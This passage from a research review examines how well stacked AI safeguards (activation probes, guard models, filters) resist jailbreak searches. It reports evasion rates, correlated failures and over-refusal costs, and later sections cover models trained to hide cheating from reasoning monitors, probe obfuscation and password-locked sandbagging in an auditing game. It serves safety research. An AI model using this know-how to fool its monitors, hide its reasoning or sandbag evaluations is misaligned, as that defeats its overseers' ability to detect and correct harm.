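The monitor does this at the last token of the prompt, takes the 100 highest-scoring tokens for each layer, and checks them against a list of safety-related words. Higher-ranked matches count for more. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a level that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed.

Mosafer tested the monitor on four models with between 135 million and 9 billion parameters. When a search optimised prompts only to make the model comply, the monitor flagged 22% of them on the smallest model and none on the other three. When the search also tried to avoid triggering the monitor, the monitor flagged none on any of the four. The zeros on the three larger models don't show successful evasion, because the monitor had also flagged none there when the search ignored it.

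The monitor's results on plain harmful prompts help to explain why. It flagged only 20% of them on the 135-million-parameter model and 33% on a 500-million-parameter model, so it was mostly uninformative on these models. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model it flagged 80%, but prompts optimised only for compliance removed that signal as a side effect. An adversary may therefore get past such a monitor without knowing that it exists.

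These tests are small, some with only 15 prompts, and "success" mostly means that the model began its answer by agreeing. One judge model rated at most 13% of the answers harmful, and a second rated up to 47% harmful. Many of the attempts would therefore not count as evasion under this report's definition, which requires that the answer is harmful and the detector does not trigger.

High test scores also don't guarantee that a probe will work on other data. Wang and colleagues trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training, but often failed almost completely on other collections of harmful prompts. One probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 99.4% accuracy to 0.4%, although no one had optimised the prompts it failed on against it.

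Wang and colleagues traced the failure to wording. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without access to the model, was nearly as accurate as the probes on the familiar collections. The researchers then replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% when the researchers phrased the same innocent requests differently. The probes had learned the typical form of a harmful question, even though the models could identify the harm when asked.

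Long prompts can have a similar effect. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short cyberattack requests but 99% of those inside very long prompts. A probe they selected for further work, which combines the token scores in a better way, missed only 3% on long prompts, so the activations still contained the signal needed to detect these requests.

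### Detectors that keep part of their recall

The better probe design missed 8.6% of plain attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to look more innocent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, also missed 8.6% of the plain attacks but only 21% of the rewritten ones. Nobody had optimised the rewritten attacks against the probe, so an adversary who did would probably evade it more often. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which studies models trained against probes, acknowledges that attacks not adapted to a probe cannot show that it is secure.

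Another probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed only 4% of the disguised attacks, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, so it would be of little use in production.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that reads activations while the model begins its response. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attempt in two kinds of adapted attack. It caught only 65% of prompts chosen to give it a low score, and 30% of those prompts succeeded. On a Mistral model, the corresponding probe caught none of the adapted attacks. In another test, the Llama probe stopped every attack, but it also stopped every harmless prompt in the same style, so the paper does not count this as detection.

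Mosafer reports a more encouraging result for a version of the Jacobian monitor that learns from examples which word counts indicate danger. When the search targeted this detector on three models, it kept the detector from raising an alarm, but the attack succeeded in only 7% of attempts on one model and in none on the other two. Mosafer concludes that the adversary could avoid detection only by giving up the harmful answer.

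The evidence for this is thin. In the same series of tests, attacks that did not try to evade the learned detector had succeeded only 13% of the time on two of the models and never on the third, so the improvement is only a couple of prompts. The detector also flagged just 53%, 13% and 0% of plain harmful prompts on the three models. A larger test would be best run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the detector flagged 53%. If attacks on that model still failed whenever the detector did not flag them, the detector would be picking up something the model cannot easily produce harmful answers without.

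## Does an input that passes one kind of detector pass the others?

A guard model that reads the text may still flag a prompt that gets past a probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed could test this because their seven safeguards include an 8-billion-parameter guard model, which reads both prompts and answers, as well as the two probes. A likelihood filter blocks prompts whose words the model assigns low probability, and a token-anomaly test checks only the surface of the text, without using a model. The other two safeguards, the system prompt that encourages refusal and the vote over altered copies of the prompt, change how the model answers instead of blocking anything themselves.

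The protected models were again Vicuna and the more cautious Llama-2. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard with two different automated searches, both of which had access to that safeguard. The searches looked for prompts that would produce harmful answers to the same 100 harmful requests. The longer search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request and the shorter one only 24. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times with fresh random choices, and used language models that took no part in the searches to judge whether the answers were harmful.

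### Requests, prompts and the whole stack

The study measures three quantities separately. Request overlap is the extent to which the same requests succeed against different safeguards when the adversary can reword them. Prompt overlap is the extent to which two safeguards fail on the same wording. The third quantity is the breach rate of the assembled stack. Only prompt overlap fits the joint-miss formula.

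A small invented example shows why you can't work out any one of these from the others. An adversary has four harmful requests. For each, it searches for a prompt that gets past a guard, and separately for one that gets past a probe. We then test every prompt it found on both detectors. Finally, the adversary attacks both detectors together.

| | Requests that succeed against the guard alone | Requests that succeed against the probe alone | Prompts found that pass both | Requests that succeed against the pair |
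|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 of 8 | none |
| Case B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 of 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Case C | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 4 of 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

In cases A and B, both detectors are vulnerable on all four requests, but no prompt passes both because the adversary used a different wording for each detector. The adversary would have to attack both detectors together to find out whether another wording passes both. In case C, the detectors have no vulnerable requests in common, yet every prompt found passes both. This can happen because a search has a limited budget and depends partly on luck. The search against the probe failed to find prompts for requests 1 and 2, although such prompts existed.

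### The same requests succeed with no safeguard at all

For each safeguard on Vicuna, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests succeeded in the longer search, then calculated the correlation between each pair of records. The correlations range from 0.488 to 0.646 among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

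But two runs of the same search with no safeguard correlate at 0.620 on average, and that agreement can't come from a weakness in any safeguard. Only five of the 15 pairs exceed this baseline. The largest excess, 0.026 for the two probes, is too small to be meaningful, because the three estimates averaged for the baseline range from 0.564 to 0.658 and a typical confidence interval for a pair is 0.34 wide.

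Differences in difficulty between requests are enough to produce correlations of this size. Suppose 70 of the 100 requests succeed 95% of the time and the other 30 succeed 15% of the time, whichever safeguard is in place. Two safeguards that do nothing would then correlate at 0.65. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for software versions. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request had succeeded without a safeguard, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so request difficulty accounts for 71% of the association.

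The correlations are well above zero, so it would be wrong to assume that the safeguards fail independently, whatever the cause. But the correlations don't show that the safeguards share a weakness, because they would be about as high without any safeguards. A modest shared weakness could still exist, since some correlation remains after the adjustment and the intervals are wide.

The six pairs that include the guard model correlate at only 0.014 to 0.110. They look much closer to independent largely because the detectors' evasion rates differ so much. The longer search got past the guard in 3% of attempts and the likelihood filter in 72%, and with rates that far apart the correlation can't exceed about 0.11. The correlation between the guard and the filter is at that limit, so nearly every request that got past the guard also got past the filter.

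The shorter search led to the same conclusion. Its baseline was 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded it, by 0.030. The comparison failed on Llama-2 because only about 15% of attempts succeeded without a safeguard and the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.171 to 0.504.

### One prompt against every safeguard

To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from one repetition of the longer search on Vicuna. They took 100 from the search against each of the seven safeguards and 100 from the search with no safeguard, then ran all 800 prompts against every safeguard.

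| Safeguard in place | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Prompts that obtained a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly test | 7 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 0 | 71.3% |
| Vote over altered copies | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% |

Four of the seven safeguards almost never changed the outcome. The guard model blocked 786 prompts, and 11 of the 14 it let through obtained a harmful answer. The guard raised no more false alarms than the middle-layer probe. With either in place, 26% of the benchmark's matching harmless prompts went unanswered, compared with 8% with no safeguard.

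How much a second detector helps depends on which one is already in use. On these prompts, adding the guard to the middle-layer probe would cut the breach rate from 71.1% to at most 1.4%. Adding the probe to the guard could lower the rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked anything, so both have the same record as the unprotected model and correlate perfectly with each other. The correlation alone would have misleadingly suggested that they have exactly the same blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed the problem only because they also scored the model without safeguards, and they recommend that anyone who runs such a comparison do the same.

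A detector that blocks few prompts on Vicuna may still be useful on another model. The token-anomaly test blocked only 7 prompts on Vicuna, but it blocked 295 of the 800 that the searches produced for Llama-2. Many of those 295 would otherwise have worked, while most of the prompts that the middle-layer probe blocked on Llama-2 would have failed anyway.

### From the probe to the guard

The same 800 prompts also show whether a prompt found by attacking one safeguard works against another. Each row below covers 100 prompts from one search on Vicuna, and each column gives the share that got a harmful answer.

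| Prompts found against | With the middle-layer probe | With the guard model | With no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 2% | 73% |
| Early-layer probe | 72% | 0% | 73% |
| Vote over altered copies | 59% | 1% | 74% |
| Guard model | 77% | 3% | 78% |
| No safeguard | 75% | 1% | 76% |

Of the 100 prompts found against the middle-layer probe, 73 obtained a harmful answer with the probe in place, but only two did with the guard in place. If the two detectors had acted as a single larger target for this search, most of the 73 should have passed both.

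This is limited evidence, partly because the search did not have to target the probe in order to pass it. Prompts found with no safeguard in place passed it almost as often, even though the probe had caught 89 of the 100 requests in their plain form. Disguising a request well enough to make Vicuna comply was evidently enough to hide it from the probe. The prompts in the top row are therefore not the result of a difficult evasion that might have transferred to other detectors.

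The guard also resisted this search in general. Even prompts found by searching against the guard obtained a harmful answer in only three cases out of 100, just one prompt different from the result of searching against the probe. Across all seven safeguards, the choice of safeguard explains 97.7% of the variation and the choice of search explains only 0.7%, so the results mostly reflect how strong each safeguard was. To find out whether evasion is specific to one detector, researchers would need to collect many prompts that get past the guard and score them on the probe.

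The shorter search obtained harmful answers past the guard in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the longer search, although it tried a thirtieth as many candidates. It succeeded in only 22% of attempts with no safeguard, so the guard gave little protection against it. The transfer table covers only the longer search, so it is unknown how many of the prompts that got past the guard in the shorter search would also have passed the probe.

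The transfer results also come from one run on one small model, and every attempt is a single message. None of the prompts in the table came from a search against the guard and the probe together. The table therefore can't show whether any prompt can pass both and still get a harmful answer, which is the difference between case A and case B in the invented example.

### Attacks that were not aimed at the detectors

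Other studies have run different kinds of detector on the same attempts, mostly without an adversary who adapts to them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested detectors on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. One detector was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The patterns missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Seven actions got past both, close to the eight expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% had 29 misses in common, compared with about six expected under independence.

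The result supports the idea that adding a different kind of detector helps more than adding another of the same kind, although neither kind tested here reads activations. A detector's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it would add to the others. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the pattern detector's misses fell by 20%, but it caught no more of the inputs that a group of three judges had missed.

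The near-independence also appeared under favourable conditions. About 84% of the harmful actions came from collections that the developers had used to tune or extend the patterns. The patterns missed 52.9% of the rest. On another collection, from a third party, every detector missed most cases, and pairs of patterns and judges were about midway between complete overlap and independence. Yang adds that an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

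For probes, the evidence from ordinary data is similar. Kramár and colleagues found that running a probe and sending only the uncertain cases to a language model missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using that model less than 10% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also found a benefit from combining a probe with a classifier. They chose the weights on the same exchanges they used to measure the benefit, which tends to exaggerate it, but equal weights did almost as well. It is less clear whether the benefit comes from information found only in activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors, but left open whether some dangerous states show up only inside the model.

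The results are much less encouraging for attacks already known to work. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) compares two guard models that read the answer with a probe that reads activations. It tests them on four families of known attacks, none aimed at these detectors, with every threshold set to flag 1% of harmless cases. For each family, it reports the share of harmful answers that each detector missed, but not the share that all three missed.

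In some families, the individual miss rates are high enough to show that many harmful answers passed a probe and two guards, although nobody had tried to evade all three. In one family, the probe missed 75% of the harmful answers and the better guard missed 88%. Even if their misses overlapped as little as possible, at least 63% of the answers passed both (75 + 88 − 100). The other guard missed 90%, so at least 53% passed all three detectors. In another family, the probe missed 86% and the guards missed 77% and 85%, so at least 48% passed all three.

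Combining the probe with a guard could help more in the other two families. In one, the probe missed 33% and the better guard missed 61%, so the share that both missed could be anything from zero to 33%. In the other, a guard did better, missing 39% compared with the probe's 62%. The stronger detector varies with the attack, so a pair can do better than either detector alone.

The guards did far worse here than the guard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study did against the longer search, probably in part because they read only the answer and had to keep false alarms to 1%, while that guard also read the prompt and had no such limit. The strict threshold can't be the whole explanation, because on the hardest family one guard scored harmful answers lower than harmless ones more often than not, so no threshold would have made it useful.

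### Who recognises the harm?

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared a detector that uses a model's internal signals with methods that read the answer, on the same attempts, in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B disguised versions of 100 harmful requests. Their detector gives its score before the model answers, based on attention weights, the internal numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The guard model Llama Guard 3 then read the answers and labelled 27 of them harmful.

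At a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, the internal detector caught 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only four of the 27 successful ones. A successful attack had a 22% chance of scoring higher than a failed one, so the detector tended to rate successful attacks as less harmful. When the guard model read only the prompts, that chance was 50.7%, so it did not tend to score successful attacks lower.

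This is good evidence that the two kinds of detector have different blind spots, at least for prompts that nobody had optimised against either. But the activations still contained some information about the danger. Luo and colleagues trained another classifier on the same activations to predict which attacks would succeed. It ranked successes above failures 93% of the time on requests it had not seen, and 72.5% of the time on a separate collection of prompts. An input that evades one detector that reads a model's internal state may therefore still be caught by another.

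When applied to the answers, Llama Guard caught all 27 successful attacks, but only because its own labels defined success. An independent judge, Qwen3-14B, labeled 14 of the answers harmful, all of them among the 27. The internal detector caught only four of the 27, so it missed at least 10 of these 14. Even by the stricter judge's count, most of the successful attacks evaded the internal detector but not a detector applied to the answers.

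The same circularity affects other research on evading probes, including the study by Bailey and colleagues. An attack counts as a success only if a person or program reads the model's answer and judges it harmful. If a developer used that same judge as a detector, it would flag every successful attack in the study. These experiments show that an adversary can evade probes on the model's activations, but not that it can also fool a competent reader of the answer, because any answer that fools the judge counts as a failed attack.

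However, a developer can't simply deploy the judge, because it often has information that a live detector lacks. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, graded answers against a rubric written for each target question, but a guard in production has no such rubric because its developer doesn't know in advance what each user wants. A judge also doesn't have to keep false alarms low. Luo and colleagues excluded one judge from their conclusions because it marked about 30% of plain refusals as successful attacks, which would make it useless as a detector. The guards that Aremu and colleagues tested missed most of the answers in the hardest families, although the study's judge had correctly classified all of them as harmful.

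Some detectors that read text may also share a probe's blind spot. The guards and probes that Sadhu and colleagues tested barely responded to the rule they were supposed to apply, and a separate study of a probe for safety harms reached the same conclusion. Both kinds of detector seem to react more to a generally risky tone than to whether the context permits the content. If so, an adversary could evade both by writing a harmful answer in an innocuous tone.

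Automated judges also miss harmful answers in practice. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one of the researchers labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated verdicts and considered 494 of them harmful. The judges had flagged only 342 of these, or 69%. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the rate for ordinary answers is probably higher. The labels also reflect one person's judgement, but if they are correct, the judges missed 152 harmful answers, which were originally counted as failed attacks.

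## How much does a whole stack stop when it is attacked as a whole?

Measuring a stack's breach rate requires attacking the stack as a whole. Researchers did this with image classifiers several years before they did it with language models.

### What happened with image classifiers

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "cat", to a picture. Changes too small for a person to notice can make it assign the wrong label. Efforts to build classifiers that resist such changes mostly failed, so researchers tried to detect the manipulated pictures instead.

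Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors and evaded them all. For each detector, they measured how much more an adversary had to change a picture to evade it than to fool the unprotected classifier. Five detectors made no difference, three made a slight difference, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of manipulated pictures when the adversary ignored it, but an adversary who knew about it evaded it every time with changes only about 10% larger.

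*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examines whether combining defences makes them harder to evade. It tests two defences whose designers chose components to cover each other's weaknesses, and a third assembled for the paper from three unrelated detectors. An adversary who knew the defences evaded all three combinations. Evading the three unrelated detectors together required barely more change to an image than evading the strongest of them alone.

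Later tests gave similar results. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers who adapted their attacks got past more than 50 defences published at leading conferences. The field responded with public leaderboards that test every defence the same way.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detection is not much easier than robust classification, because a good detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts all unmodified pictures and flags every misleading change up to some size ε. It can be used to build a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2 without rejecting any picture. Given a changed picture, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's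 label. The search always succeeds because the original picture is within that distance. The picture it finds is at most ε from the original, so the detector would have flagged it if its label were wrong.

The search would take far too long to be practical, but the proof can still be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The same reasoning applies to a stack that blocks whenever any of its detectors raises an alarm, because such a stack is formally a single detector.

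*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even this simple image problem as largely unsolved, and language models as harder still to protect and test. An attacker has to keep changes to an image small but can write anything in a prompt. However, an image attack only needs to cause a wrong label, while a prompt has to produce a detailed and useful answer, which another detector can check before the user sees it. The image failures are therefore a reason to distrust untested stacks of language-model detectors, but not proof that such stacks must fail.

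Independent tests may also be rarer for language models, because attacks on them need much more computation, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite two exceptions: *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), which defeated a complete pipeline of safeguards, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which broke defences that had appeared robust against fixed sets of attacks.

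### Seven safeguards attacked together

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked several combinations of their seven safeguards on Vicuna, using the longer of their two searches. They compared the results with a prediction based on tests of each safeguard alone. The prediction counts a request as a breach only if it had succeeded against every safeguard in the combination in those tests. Each row below covers 300 attempts.

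| Safeguards in the stack | Predicted breach rate | Measured breach rate | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly test | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Middle-layer and early-layer probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and system prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly test and vote over altered copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All six except the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
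| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

No pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. The first three pairs gave essentially no protection compared with having no safeguard, when the search succeeded in 74% of attempts. None of the four pairs includes the guard model, so the study does not show how hard it is to get past a guard paired only with a probe.

Together, the six safeguards without the guard did somewhat better than the best of them, the vote over altered copies, did alone. Adding the other five to the vote was predicted to lower the breach rate by 17.4 percentage points, but it lowered the rate by only 7.4. Even that gain is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the six together (51% to 62%) and the vote alone (59% to 70%) overlap.

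Adding the guard reduced breaches to seven in 300 attempts, compared with nine for the guard alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The guard stopped so much of this search that it left almost nothing for the other six to catch, so the experiment can't show whether they would help against an adversary who often gets past the guard.

### Why separate tests make a stack look stronger

The measured breach rate was higher than predicted in every row, and for all but the seven-member stack, the difference is too consistent to be random error. One cause is that a search sometimes fails by chance on a request where it could have succeeded. The prediction uses a separate search against each member and counts a request as safe if any of those searches fails. An adversary who attacks the assembled stack runs only one search, so there is only one opportunity for a chance failure.

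The same error appears when there are no safeguards. Two runs of the search against unprotected Vicuna each succeeded on about 74% of requests, and their results had a correlation of 0.62. By the joint-miss formula, both runs would succeed on about 67% of requests:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

If each run had faced a different but completely useless detector, the separate tests would predict a 67% breach rate for the pair, but the true rate would be 74%. This seven-point error is about as large as the gaps for the four real pairs, which range from 6.7 to 8.7 points.

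Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between the members. That may partly explain the gap for the larger stack, but it can hardly explain the one for the first pair. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly test only accept or reject a prompt, and they rejected almost none of the prompts this search produced.

The error grows with the number of safeguards. In the earlier example, a search succeeds 95% of the time on 70 of the 100 requests and 15% of the time on the other 30, whatever the safeguard. One search succeeds on about 71% of requests, but six separate searches all succeed on only about 51%.

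Separate tests can also make a stack look weaker than it is. In case A of the earlier invented example, each detector is easy to evade, but only with prompts that the other catches, so the predicted evasion rate for the stack would be far too high. This hardly mattered here because most of these safeguards blocked so little that one prompt usually passed several. It could matter a lot for a guard and a probe that are both strong and miss different prompts.

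### A different search

The guard model's good result depended heavily on the search. The shorter search got past it in 19.3% of attempts and the longer one in 3.0%, although the shorter search used a thirtieth as many prompts. Of the 300 attempts, 55 succeeded only with the shorter search, six only with the longer one, and three with both. More effort can't explain the difference, so the shorter search's prompts must have been of a kind that the guard detects less well.

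Unlike the guard, the system prompt that encourages refusal helped only against the shorter search, reducing its success rate from 22% to 7%. The longer search succeeded 75% of the time with the prompt and 74% without it. A developer who tested only with the longer search would therefore keep the guard and drop the system prompt, but would make the opposite choice after testing only with the shorter one.

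This is some of the best evidence in the study for combining different safeguards, although one of the two is not a detector. Together, the two might keep the breach rate low against both searches, but Alotaibi and Ahmed did not attack that pair. They ran the shorter search only against single safeguards, so the 2.3% breach rate for all seven together applies only to the longer search. They list as a limitation that a real adversary could switch between kinds of attack or combine them.

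Automated searches may also miss attacks that people would find. Rando and colleagues note that human experts still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, whereas automated methods find the strongest attacks on image classifiers.

### A more cautious model

On the more cautious Llama-2, the longer search never breached the full stack in 300 attempts, though the true breach rate could still be as high as about 1%. The search succeeded in 14.7% of attempts with no safeguard and in 1.3% with the guard alone.

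The result is less impressive because the stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed tried, and a system that refuses everything will block every attack. Of those prompts, 100 were written to match the harmful ones and 400 came from another benchmark. Many of the refusals came from Llama-2 itself, which refused 50% of the matched prompts and 88% of the others without any safeguards.

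Without the guard, the other six safeguards let through 6.3% of attempts on Llama-2, compared with the 1.3% predicted from separate tests. The system prompt alone let through 5.3%, so the five additional safeguards gave no measurable benefit.

### The cost in refused requests

Vicuna is a better model for measuring false refusals because it refuses only 8% of the matched harmless prompts without safeguards.

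| Safeguards on Vicuna | Harmful attempts that succeeded | Matched harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3.0% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57.3% | 82% |
| All seven | 2.3% | 83% |

Adding the guard to the six other safeguards would be an easy decision, because it prevents almost all the remaining breaches and refuses only one more harmless prompt in 100. But adding the six to the guard raises false refusals from 26% to 83% and prevents at most a few more breaches by this search.

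Developers could not have predicted the stack's refusal rate on harmless prompts from separate tests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each of the seven safeguards alone, 60 of the 100 matched harmless prompts were refused by at least one. The assembled stack refused those 60 and another 23. On 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures needless refusals, the figure rose from 90% in the separate tests to 99.5% for the stack.

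Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals mainly to the two safeguards that change how the model answers. Vicuna may still answer a harmless question with only one of these safeguards, but with both it reads damaged copies of the question under an instruction that encourages refusal. It may then refuse most of the copies, which makes the vote return a refusal.

The seven safeguards often refused the same prompts when tested separately. Because of this overlap, separate testing predicted 60% false refusals on the matched prompts, rather than the 81% it would have predicted if the refusals had been independent. But interaction between the safeguards cancelled the whole benefit of the overlap.

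Detectors that only accept or reject would probably block far fewer harmless prompts, since they can't cause this kind of interaction. The share blocked would also be lower for ordinary requests, because both sets of harmless prompts consist of difficult cases. Cunningham and colleagues' production system, for example, flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

### Tests of systems in public use

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading AI companies' safeguards by attacking them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the attacks did more than get prompts past the detectors.

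However, the effort required had increased. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and measured how long an expert needed to find an attack that obtained answers about biological misuse. It took 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. Some companies had first added several layers of protection, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known gaps. AISI does not separate the effects of these measures, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from using different kinds of detector.

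Protection also varied greatly between subjects. Companies often build extra monitors for a single kind of harm, such as biological misuse, and AISI found the same systems much easier to breach on other subjects. The systems answered some harmful requests without any attack. An adversary therefore needs to evade only the detectors that cover the request, even if the company has many more.

More recent reports are consistent with this. AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in end-to-end biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

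FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures the effort an attack takes in money instead of hours. In July 2026 it estimated how much an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives results for four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

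FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. But the estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and for some models expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The $14,000 figure is therefore best read as the cost of this automated search, not of defeating the safeguards by other methods.

None of these tests compares a stack of similar detectors with a stack of different ones. Cunningham and colleagues made the closest comparison, paying people to attack four successive versions of Anthropic's safeguards. They counted a serious vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

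| Version | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Cascade of a probe and an exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

The last two rows come close to the comparison that matters here, because the final version replaced one of two similar classifiers with a probe. That version had the lowest rate, but the rate is based on a single vulnerability. If it had been as vulnerable as the cascade before it, testers would have found an average of about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none almost half the time. The two versions also protected different models.

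The single vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find, and nobody in the programme found an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the programme found such an attack on the cascade of two classifiers either, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

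## What happens when the model itself is the adversary?

The people and programs that attacked those stacks could change only the prompts. When the model itself is the adversary, a single change in its weights can alter its activations, reasoning text and actions at once.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al.) examines five sources of evidence for overseeing a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations and circuits, the design of its memory, and training that makes it more honest. All five depend on the model being overseen, so even if a developer builds detectors that work independently of one another, their evidence still comes from the same model.

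A shared cause can make detectors fail together far more often than their individual miss rates suggest. Suppose a probe, a reasoning monitor and an action monitor each independently miss 10% of violations when the model conceals nothing. All three then miss 0.1%. If the model conceals 5% of its violations, and each detector misses 80% of those, again independently, each detector's overall miss rate rises only to 13.5%. But the share that all three miss rises to about 2.7%, and the model concealed nearly all of these.

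A model may find some things harder to hide than others. It can leave a plan out of its reasoning, but if it deletes a database, the command still appears in the record of its actions.

The reason a model evades its detectors affects what an experiment shows about this risk. Training pressure can teach a model to evade detectors even when nobody intended it. Researchers also deliberately train or instruct models to evade detectors, which tests whether the models can do it, not whether they are inclined to. There is much less evidence about models evading detectors without being trained or asked to.

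### Training against a detector

The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes how OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o in 2025 to read another model's reasoning during training. The model often wrote openly that it planned to cheat on programming tasks. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. The cheating still appeared in the code, where a monitor that checks actions could look for it.

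Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text does not always do this much damage. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training, and concluded that this probably had little effect on how well monitors could read them. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found OpenAI's evidence fairly convincing, and said it removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

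Researchers have also trained models against probes. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models learned to evade probes that score single tokens, but not probes that score the whole text. In *Neural Chameleons* (December 2025), McGuinness and colleagues found that a model trained to hide harmless topics from probes also hid safety-relevant ones from probes it had never encountered. Using groups of probes reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

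The second result means a developer can't fully protect a probe by keeping it out of training. But both experiments were designed to change the activations while leaving the model's text mostly unchanged, so neither shows that the model would have evaded a behavioural monitor.

### An auditing game

A model that sandbags, or secretly underperforms, is hard for behavioural monitors to catch because the only outward sign may be a wrong answer. If a model sandbags on tests of dangerous abilities, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could detect models that researchers had trained to sandbag.

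A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to cause false alarms.

A separate "blue team" had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three harmless models, but at 25% for Cedar, which was sandbagging, and recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release.

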